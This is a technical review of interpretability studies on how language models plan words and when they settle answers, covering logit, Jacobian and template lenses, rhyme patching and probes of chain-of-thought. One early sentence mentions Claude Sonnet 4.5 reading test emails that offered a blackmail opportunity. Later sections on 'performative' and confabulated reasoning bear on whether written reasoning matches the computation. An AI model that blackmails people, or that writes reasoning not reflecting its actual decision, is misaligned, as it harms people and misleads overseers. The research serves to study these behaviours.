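The logit lens works poorly in early layers, because information there may lie along different directions than at the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a normalization step, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes the score of a token as

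score = u · (J h)

where h is the state and u is the token's vector in the output step. J is a matrix that describes how a small change to a state in that layer affects the last layer's states, at the same position and later ones, on average over a thousand texts. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

Both lenses can show a concept whole only if it has its own token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read test emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black". On a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the lens showed "phot". "Prompt injection" appeared as two separate words, which a reader has to combine.

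The Anthropic researchers measured this limit on 126 questions, each with an unstated intermediate concept one to four tokens long. The lens often showed single-token concepts among its top ten entries, but did so far less often as concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens did not help. Interventions that replaced one concept's direction with another's often changed the answer to match when both concepts were single tokens, but much less often when they were longer.

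The main remedy for the Jacobian lens's failures on long words is the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, it averages the model's states at points in many passages where that word would come next, then adjusts the average to distinguish it from those of other words. This lens decoded "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and it worked about equally well for words of every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The concepts were therefore in the model's states all along, and the Jacobian lens had failed to detect them. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept.

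This dependence on tokens matters when comparing models that split numbers differently. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A model with digit tokens has no token for 21. The lens could show a 2, but that could be the start of 21 or 27, or the number 2 itself. If researchers found whole results in a model with whole-number tokens and only first digits in a model with digit tokens, the difference could come entirely from the lens. A probe trained on each digit avoids this problem.

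Swapping one concept for another can fail even when each has its own token. When the researchers swapped countries in questions about capitals, languages and the like, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases, but the same method never worked for small numbers written as words. The researchers suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the directions that the lens reads, or represents them differently from the tokens that name them.

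The logit-lens results in Datta and colleagues do not have the token problem, because the counts 1, 2 and 3 are single tokens. They found that the last layer raised the probability of the models' habitual wrong answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B, which they describe as active suppression of the correct count. But they measured this only on questions that the models got wrong, where a wrong count has to be more probable than the correct one by the end. The result therefore shows how late the wrong count gains probability, but not that the correct count was more probable before then.

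### How stable the encoding of the input is

Experiments with the Jacobian lens show that the stable encoding of the input is less sharply separated from later, request-dependent computation than the probing studies together suggest.

In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after one of two questions. When it was asked to predict the next word, it correctly produced an adjective, but the lens did not show "adjective" at any position in the passage. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, the lens showed "adjective" at three positions in the passage. The passage's tokens were identical, so the earlier question must have changed the states.

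A second experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the number of characters in a line, which Claude can track to break lines at the right width. No numbers appeared in the lens when Claude only had to continue a text, but when it was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one example. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. Eleven passages showed the same pattern. The causal role of the same latent quantity therefore depended on the request, which counts against the strongest format-independence claim.

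Another test suggests how this can fit with Waldis and colleagues' finding that text states barely changed. The Anthropic researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and gave it similar instructions about tense, part of speech and capital letters. The name of the imagined property rose strongly in the lens. But a linear probe for the property itself, with the lens directions removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six. So the request seems to add a small component to a large, stable encoding. The lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the states.

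The probes in Waldis and colleagues could easily miss such a component. They averaged over all tokens of the text, which dilutes anything that appears at only a few positions, while the output was a single token. This alone may explain some of the difference between ±0.7 and ±2.2 points. A probe for a yes-or-no verdict also measures only whether the verdict can be decoded, so it would not show whether the model had begun to represent the name of the property as well, or had moved the verdict to a different direction.

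Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern with letters as answers, so binary labels cannot explain the whole pattern. Averaging cannot explain it either, since their conclusions held whether they used the word's last token or the mean of its tokens. The reliance on linear probes is a more serious limitation of the spelling results. Waldis and colleagues also tried small neural networks as probes and found the same pattern across layers, but Acharya and colleagues did not try them on the word's tokens. If a nonlinear probe could read more there, the late signal in large models might be information that was already present at the word, converted into a form that a linear probe can read.

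Acharya and colleagues also tested directly whether a question changes the encoding of a word that follows it. They compared *The last letter of the word "cat" is* with *In the word "cat", the last letter is*, probing only the tokens of "cat". Putting the question first improved decoding of the last letter by 2.1 points on average, but only 11 of 16 models showed an improvement. Changing "The word" to "In the word" before "cat" made a larger difference, 4.1 points, so there was no sign that the models prepared the answer while reading the word.

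For word length, however, putting the question first improved decoding at the word's last token by 8.9 points, with gains in all 16 models, while the harmless change of wording added 6.3. This was not one of the main predictions, and the longer wording before the word could still be responsible. But word length is the only property in the table that is barely stored at the word, and the line lengths in Claude are likewise absent from any single token. A request may change how the model encodes the input mainly when the tokens do not already supply the requested information.

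## Planning experiments: when a later word is chosen

A model asked for a word's length needs the result almost at once. In rhyming verse, the rhyming word may be eight tokens away. The model could choose that word before it starts the line and write the line to lead up to it, or it could start writing and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so the text alone doesn't show which one the model used.

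The best-known evidence for an early choice comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing a feature for words that rhyme with "it" made the line end in "jaguar".

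Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so other researchers have used open models to find out how common this is.

### Reading the rhyme and changing it

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched fourteen Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, for planning sites. These are positions and layers where the model's internal state contains information about a later word and affects which word the model produces.

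They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the break did far better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the break also clearly beat probes at the first token of the new line. This gap grew with model size in Gemma-3, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear gap.

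Next they used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". If the model uses the patched state, the line it writes next should rhyme with the other word in the pair. After patching, the model continued one "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

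The table shows how often the rhyme switched when the states in all layers at one position were replaced, out of 100 attempts per model and position.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B had a planning site at the line break. The other large models kept using the state at the earlier rhyme word, even though probes could decode the coming rhyme at the break. The break attends to the rhyme word just before it, so its state can contain information about the sound that no later token uses. According to Ma and Rui, an earlier steering study, *What's the plan?* (2026), similarly found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the rhyme word.

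### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows where in its 62 layers the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. In the early layers, replacing the state at the rhyme word switches the rhyme. Around layer 30 this largely stops working, and replacing the state at the line break begins to work, a shift Ma and Rui call a handoff. The effect at the line break peaks at layer 33, where 63% of the new lines rhyme with the other word.

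Attention has to carry the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. At the break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 put 95–99% of their attention on the rhyme word. Replacing the outputs of these three heads had almost no effect, but replacing the outputs of the five heads that attend most to the rhyme word switched the rhyme in 46% of cases.

A stricter test isolated the route through these heads:

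1. Run the model on the "fright" line, but replace the state at "fright" with the one from "fear", and save what each head then writes at the line break.
2. Run the model on the unchanged "fright" line and insert only the saved outputs of the five heads.

Only information that went from the rhyme word through these heads to the break can now change the rhyme. It changed the rhyme in 57% of cases. Ma and Rui got 63% by replacing the entire state at the best layer, so these heads account for 90% of that effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the feed-forward networks at the break.

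Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, but a separate steering test with ten rhyme sounds supports the result. Steering at the break in layers 30–40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the intended rhyme 85–95% of the time, but had no visible effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Ma and Rui also warn that an inserted state might influence the output in a way that the model's own state does not. This is less likely here because replacing the state at the earlier rhyme word stops having an effect in the upper layers. If the new line still took its rhyme from that word in those layers, the replacement should still work.

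The model may carry only a rhyme sound to the line break. The researchers counted any word that rhymed with the replacement as a success, so their patching results don't show that Gemma-3-27B has picked a particular word by then. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks particular words is stronger, because suppressing one candidate word led it to use another with the same rhyme.

Tokenization also affects which token to patch. Qwen3 and Llama-3 encode a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma-3 uses two. The rhyme word is therefore one token before the break in Qwen3 and Llama-3, but two tokens before it in Gemma-3. Always patching one token before the break would change the rhyme word in Qwen3 but the comma in Gemma-3-27B, where patching does almost nothing. The separate comma can't explain the handoff by itself, since the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate the comma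 and show no handoff. Size can't explain it by itself either, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and shows no handoff.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

A state that encodes a rhyme sound may only carry information from the previous line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. When a model completes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". That isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

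The simplest test of both conditions uses prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent the noun before writing it. The test set had 458 descriptions, and a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of them. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrote "an" in some of the cases that called for it, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80% of those cases.

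The smaller models sometimes fail even when they have the necessary knowledge. In a similar subtraction task about animals leaving, small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

The study used transcoders, separate networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers with features that are easier to interpret. At the word "is", Qwen-3 14B had active features for "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help.

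These changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a". The models write "a" by default, so the planned noun matters mainly when the default is wrong. The effect was also much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, which suggests that the noun features work largely through the features that promote "an".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that models also choose "is" in "there is 1 dog left", which is harder to explain as a stock phrase than "an accountant". If "an accountant" were a single stored phrase, choosing "an" would involve no planning. The evidence from other languages is mixed. The models had few planning features for Spanish nouns, and even the best model chose "la" in less than 60% of the cases that required it. In ten Chinese examples, swapping the planned noun's features produced the matching measure word 20% of the time in the smallest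 model and up to 52% in larger ones.

### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Qwen-3 14B produced a full rhyme in about 60% of couplets, but the rhyme seems to have little effect on how it writes most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line end become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings over features for the rhyme sound.

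Experiments on the detecting features support this account. When the researchers boosted these features near the start of a line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. When the researchers suppressed the features, those models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

The study also tested whether models prepare for a rhyme. When the researchers replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with another one, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets the condition for forward planning, but a model can also meet it by remembering the rhyme sound from the first line and using it later.

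To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the line written under steering and from the original line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the earlier words written under steering did not make that rhyme easier to reach. In the larger models, steering changed the earlier words more than random sampling did, but the researchers found no sign in this test that the changes prepared for the rhyme.

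This agrees with the patching results for Qwen3, where the rhyme word stayed important and the line break did not. The researchers found some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few couplet circuits had a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led up to the word. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent and contained the word with a suitable lead-up.

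*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies it, which makes "accountant" easier to predict. Losses on later tokens can still train the model to prepare for them, through the pre-caching described earlier, but the model never continues from its own wrong article. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan, though the study did not test this.

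### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning without fixing in advance how far ahead the model might plan. They call a feature a planning feature if it promotes a later token and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. They call it improvisation if a feature that promotes the later token affects that token only at the step just before it appears.

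Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met the criteria for planning. The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, where they combined the required sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". Gemma-2-2B therefore reached "habit" by improvising, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented it as a candidate at the line break.

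The same model did show planning when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma because it still had to specify what to sort by. Features that promote the later "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

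Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 out of the comparison. They found no rule that predicts which method the model uses, and the model could switch methods from one token to the next.

Their criteria may be too loose in some cases. One task involved the formula for tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the earliest feature they identified as planning for the 2 was in the first layer, at the word "find". A first-layer state has gone through only one round of attention, so it probably doesn't represent the formula. The feature may promote "2" for an unrelated reason. The researchers acknowledge that some features met both criteria even though most of the tokens they promote were unrelated to the task.

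The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the right formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong formula's features led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create planning. The planning tasks may also have been harder in other ways, which would explain part of the difference.

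### Predicting a reply before it begins

Besides a later word, a model could also settle in advance the length of its reply or the number of steps in a solution. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks to predict such properties from a model's state just before it starts to reply. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some larger ones on selected tasks.

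The probes could predict how long a reply would be and how many steps a solution would take. They could also predict, better than chance, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining itself. The last result bears on whether the model decides before or after it writes out its reasoning. When the models had to estimate the length of their own replies, they did much worse than the probes, and the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths.

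Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a probe could succeed by recognizing the kind of question. A request to explain how the oceans affect the climate will usually get a longer reply than a request for a capital city. The models always wrote their most likely next token, so the prompt determined each reply, and any feature of the prompt that goes with long replies would help the probe. The probes also worked on other datasets for the same task, so quirks of one dataset are an unlikely explanation, but broad questions get long answers in all such datasets. The researchers leave open whether the states influence the replies.

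*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested this for the story animals. Its probes could also predict the animal, and for Llama-3 8B they did about as well as the original probes. The researchers then replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time for every model tested, and the original animal stayed more than 70% of the time. Most of what determines the animal must therefore reach the story in other ways, such as through the story's opening sentence, which later tokens can still attend to. This test does not cover reply length.

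*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that rewards a model for matching a requested number of words and trains it to count the words in its own replies. The researchers probed Qwen2.5-7B on 100 prompts that asked for replies of 128 to 512 words. At the first token of the reply, the eventual length was hardly readable in the early layers but became readable around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, it was readable from layer 2. The probes worked best on the model trained with LARFT, and the researchers interpret this as better planning.

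However, the prompts stated the desired length, so the probe may just be decoding the requested number. The jump at layer 10 could be where attention brings that number to that position. LARFT also makes replies match the request more closely, so the requested number predicts the actual length better, even if the model represents it no differently. Prompts that don't mention length would avoid this problem.

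Zhang and colleagues did not alter the length states, but they did train models to count words. This training alone hardly changed how well the models followed length instructions. After reinforcement learning on length, however, models that had first been trained to count scored 3.9 points higher on average than models that had not. Learning to measure length can therefore help a model learn to control it, but this doesn't show that the state at the first token sets the length of the reply. Patching that state between two prompts that lead to replies of different lengths would test this directly.

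### Early, late or more than once

When a model resolves a constraint depends on the model, the task and how far away the constrained word is. Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information to the line break, while Qwen-3 14B usually retrieves it near the end of the line. But Qwen-3 14B chooses a noun early when the word just before the noun depends on that choice.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found a similar dependence on the task in small models they trained. They compressed the models' internal states into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another. In an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, the information that states before the output carried about later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a task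 of finding a path through a network, this information did not fall steadily. On short paths with two unknown stops, the early states carried more information about the second stop than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

These states also carried information about correct paths that the model did not take. In models with ordinary next-token training, they carried 7.6 times as much information about these paths as about an unrelated decoy path on short problems, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. The model may have compared the paths, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that such a signal can also come from stored relations between the places, or from what the decoder itself has learned. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only statistical dependence, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

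A model may also work out the same thing more than once. In the stories that Dong and colleagues studied, the animal the model would later name was fairly easy to read at the start of the reply, harder in the middle and easier again just before the model named it. They describe these stages as an initial plan, local writing and a final refinement. The patching results suggest a weaker interpretation, in which the prompt makes some animals more likely from the start and the model chooses one only when it has to name it.

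## Direct answers and written-out reasoning: when the result is settled

A model can put off choosing a rhyme because it gets another forward pass for every word before the rhyme. It has less room for delay when it must answer immediately. If a user asks for A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" and wants only the number, the model has to produce the 6 almost at once. If it can reason first, it can write B = 5, read that back as input and do the second addition later. These written steps are called a chain of thought. They could reflect the computation as it happens, or the model could settle the result while reading the question and then write steps that lead up to it.

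### Sub-answers in short sets of equations

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this on problems like the one above, in which every value is a single digit. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to reply. For this problem, it would copy both equations, write B = 5, repeat the first equation, substitute 5 for B and finish with A = 6.

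They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and counted a value as derived once a probe reached 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe for B exceeded 50.5% accuracy before the chain began. Accuracy for B passed 90% only in the equation "B = 5", and accuracy for the final answer passed 90% only in the last equation. The order was the same in all nine models tested, where the best score for B before the chain ranged from 29% to 67%. For A, five of the nine models had a best score of exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common answer. Before the chain, accuracy passed 90% only for the value that the question stated outright, as in "B = 2", which needed no calculation.

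Kudo and colleagues write that models "have not derived an answer at the moment when input was fed" into them and that they "compute (sub-)answers while generating the reasoning chain on the fly". This claim is about finished values. A score of 50% is well above guessing, so the states in the question do contain information related to B, but that information may not be progress towards the answer. In problems with an extra variable that doesn't affect the answer, that variable could be decoded before the chain almost as well as the sub-answer the model needed (43.7% against 47.7%).

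They also used activation patching, replacing one equation's states four layers at a time. Replacing states in the chain changed the final answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. This test favours the chain because they kept its text fixed. By the time the model writes the 6, "A = 1 + 5" is already in the text, so the model doesn't need anything it worked out earlier. The chain also repeats "B = 2 + 3" before "B = 5", giving the model a second copy of the sum.

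Kudo and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B for a shorter chain (B = 5, A = 6) and for the answer alone. The table shows the best probe accuracy before the reply began.

| Requested reply | Sub-answer B | Final answer A | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 50.5% | 17.9% | 100% |
| Short chain | 69.7% | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Answer only | 69.1% | 40.8% | 77.8% |

Probes read both values more easily when the model would need them sooner, as the minimal computation hypothesis predicts. For the sub-answer, this effect did not appear in a rerun with the same model, where probes read it at about 64% before a full chain and 63% before a direct answer. The effect may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

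### Why a probe before the answer can mislead

The rerun comes from *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026), which argues that an ordinary probe just before the answer can miss information that is there, or seem to find a computed value when it is only reading the inputs.

The argument relies on minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each word problem, changing only the last digit of one number, so any difference between the copies' states at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes everything the copies share, such as the story and its wording, and a probe trained on what remains can detect the digit alone.

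Such probes read the digit at the last prompt token with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which receives one prompt at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27, where guessing would give 0.10. Training on 45,000 questions raised its best score to only 0.52. The digit is present, but it changes the state much less than the differences between questions do, so the ordinary probe mostly misses it.

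The same method also detected tokens irrelevant to the answer. When Shalev Merin added a sentence about a park with 43 red benches, the minimal-pair probes could decode the last digit of 43 and the word "red" almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. If information about all the inputs reaches that position, a probe trained to find a sum might be computing it from the numbers being added.

The two problems don't apply equally to every study. When prompts differ only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe reads both numbers at 0.96 or better. So failed probes are less suspect in the training experiments by Baeumel and colleagues, where every prompt was a bare sum, than on word problems. For the equations in Kudo and colleagues, the greater worry is that the probes' partial successes before the chain came from reading the inputs.

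### Five tests for a computed value

Shalev Merin proposes five tests to tell a computed value from copies or mixtures of the inputs:

1. **More than copies.** A state that holds two digits separately still lets a linear probe guess their sum better than chance. The test trains the same kind of probe on plain codes of the digits and counts only accuracy above that level.
2. **Following the operation.** Each problem has a twin in which a plus becomes a minus. A computed value should change from a + b to a − b, while a general mixture of a and b would contain both all the time.
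3. **More than mixing.** Artificial states that contain copies and random mixtures, but no computed value, show how high a score on the second test can get by accident.
4. **Ranking first.** The value is compared with other combinations of the inputs. This test is only descriptive.
5. **Use.** The part of the state that encodes the value is replaced with the same part from another problem, after removing any overlap with the copied digits. If the model uses the value, its output should change to match.

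The second test measures how much of the variation in the states each candidate explains, once the copies are removed:

D₊ = share for a + b minus share for a − b, on plus problems

D₋ = share for a − b minus share for a + b, on minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A value passes if both differences are positive, I is reliably above zero, and I is at least 0.30 times N, where N is the average share explained by the combination that each problem needs. Shalev Merin chose 0.30 by multiplying 0.19, the highest ratio of I to N in 420 sets of artificial states, by 1.5 and rounding up.

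Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times for each token, passed this test on problems of the form a + b − c, which it answered without writing the intermediate result. At the tens digit of the answer, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation on plus problems and a − b explained 0.4%. On minus problems, the figures were 0.1% and 0.8%. That makes I about 0.45% and N 0.7%, a ratio of roughly 0.64. But the signal is tiny. The test also used the units digit, for which a + b is indistinguishable from the finished answer with c added back. Replacing this value moved the answer in only 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model uses it.

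Shalev Merin also checked the tests on cases with a known answer. The first version of the second test failed to detect a sum that the model was about to write, so a revised version replaced it. The test of use did better. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires the country but never names it. At the city's name, replacing the part of the state that represented the country with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last prompt token, probes read the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing it there had no effect.

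### Swapping states between the question and the answer

On the problems from Kudo and colleagues, the first test was positive everywhere and the second was unclear everywhere. The model therefore combines the digits of the sub-sum in some way before it replies, but this could be general mixing. When the model writes out its reasoning, the tests can't settle whether it has worked out the sub-answer before it starts writing.

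For direct answers, a simpler intervention is more informative. Shalev Merin took pairs of problems and replaced one problem's states with the other's in every layer at five positions, from the first token after the sub-answer's equation to the equals sign that introduces the answer. If the model works out the sub-answer when it reads the equation and carries it forward through these positions, the swap should bring in the other problem's sub-answer.

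Suppose the first problem is A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, and the second is A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1. Both answers are 6. If the second problem's B replaces the first's, the model should answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is wrong for both problems. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer. In each cell, the first figure is for pairs that differ in the first digit of the sub-sum, and the second is for pairs that differ in the second digit.

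| Pairs of problems | Swap at the five positions | Swap at the digit's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, different sub-answer | 0.3%, 0.2% | 90%, 88% |
| Different answers | 8.1%, 8.3% | 99.8%, 99.9% |

The first row is strong evidence that the model returns to the digits in the question when it needs them, rather than carrying the sub-answer forward by itself. These pairs can't show whether the model carries the finished answer forward, because both problems in a pair have the same answer. The pairs in the second row can. The swap worked in about 8% of them, above zero but below the 10% that Shalev Merin had required in advance. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, which is arguably already part of the reply.

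Replacing the digits' own tokens stopped changing the answer after layer 23 of 28, so Qwen2.5-7B must put the answer together late in the network. This fits Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B can do most simple sums at the last token, in the upper half of its layers. It also supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about sub-answers, although their kind of probe could not have established that conclusion. In the rerun, such a probe read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy at the last prompt token, even though the direct answer doesn't use that token's state. The swaps cover one model and only problems it answered correctly.

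### Settling on a verdict before writing it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured commitment without training a probe. They used the probabilities that a model itself gives to possible answers. At each token of a reply, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) is the total probability of a fixed set of phrases that mean yes, if the model wrote one of them next. A δ of 2 means that yes has 88% of the probability that the two answers share. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which the verdict it would eventually give led by at least 2, provided that this verdict stayed ahead until it appeared in the text.

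Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even and to reply in five lines, ending with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". They then changed the wording of the prompt, the answer words, or the task. The table gives averages in tokens from the start of the reply. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| Condition | Verdict appears | Preference settles | Lead |
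|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, yes/no | 43 | about 26 | 17 |
| Different prompt wording and line labels | 54 | about 34 | 20 |
| Answer words "affirmative" and "negative" | 41 | about 24 | 17 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 37 | about 5 | 31 |

The timing barely changed with the answer words but changed a lot with the task. In the even-or-odd task, the model's preference settled more than halfway through the reply, after the reasoning had begun but before the verdict. In the comparison task, it settled almost at the start. This may be because rough sizes are often enough to compare two sums, while a single wrong digit can change whether a sum is even.

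An early preference can also be wrong. The model got 84% of the comparisons right, and in eight of those it got wrong, it had settled on the wrong verdict an average of 19 tokens before stating it. The length of this lead also depends on the template, because any fixed wording between the last useful step and the verdict adds to it. A stricter replication, in which every verdict could be extracted from the text, still found a lead, but a shorter one.

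Zhang and colleagues could predict δ from the model's internal states with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 when they trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. The correlation was only about 0.38 to 0.44 when they tested a linear readout on reworded prompts it had not been trained on. It transferred better to the new answer words. A readout trained on several conditions together worked well, so the conditions share information, but training on just one of them does not find a direction that works for all. Steering the states shifted δ slightly and did not reliably change the verdict, so the measure can be used to find when a preference becomes stable but not what causes it.

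### Recall questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Both normally write long chains of thought. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

The study compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice from the first part of its reasoning. The first used a probe on the model's internal states. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. The third used a separate language model to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

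On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, since the model keeps writing as if it had not reached an answer. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between how quickly the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

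Ordinary linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance here. The successful probes combined the states of all tokens so far, using learned weights. This makes the results harder to compare with those of Kudo and colleagues, who used single-token probes and found no finished answers before the chain of thought. Their models might hold information that only a probe combining several tokens can detect. The tasks also differ, since a fact may become available when the model reads its subject, while a two-step sum has to be computed.

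A correct forced answer shows that the model can answer at that point, but it may compute the answer only when asked. Boppana and colleagues could stop the reasoning early when the probe's confidence was high, which cut token use by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science problems at similar accuracy. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer, whether or not the model had already settled on it.

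Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, report that such text is widespread. They tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, which they interpret as text written after the model has committed to an answer.

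The measure is too limited to establish that interpretation. It tracks only the correct answer, so a model confidently heading for a wrong one does not count as committed. A step counts as confabulated if there is a mismatch and the measure barely changes. This could also happen when the answer is already in the text but the lens doesn't show it, perhaps because the next token is an ordinary word like "So". Only 1.4% of the detections were cases where the measure locked onto the answer at least two steps before the text gave it, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without such an early lock.

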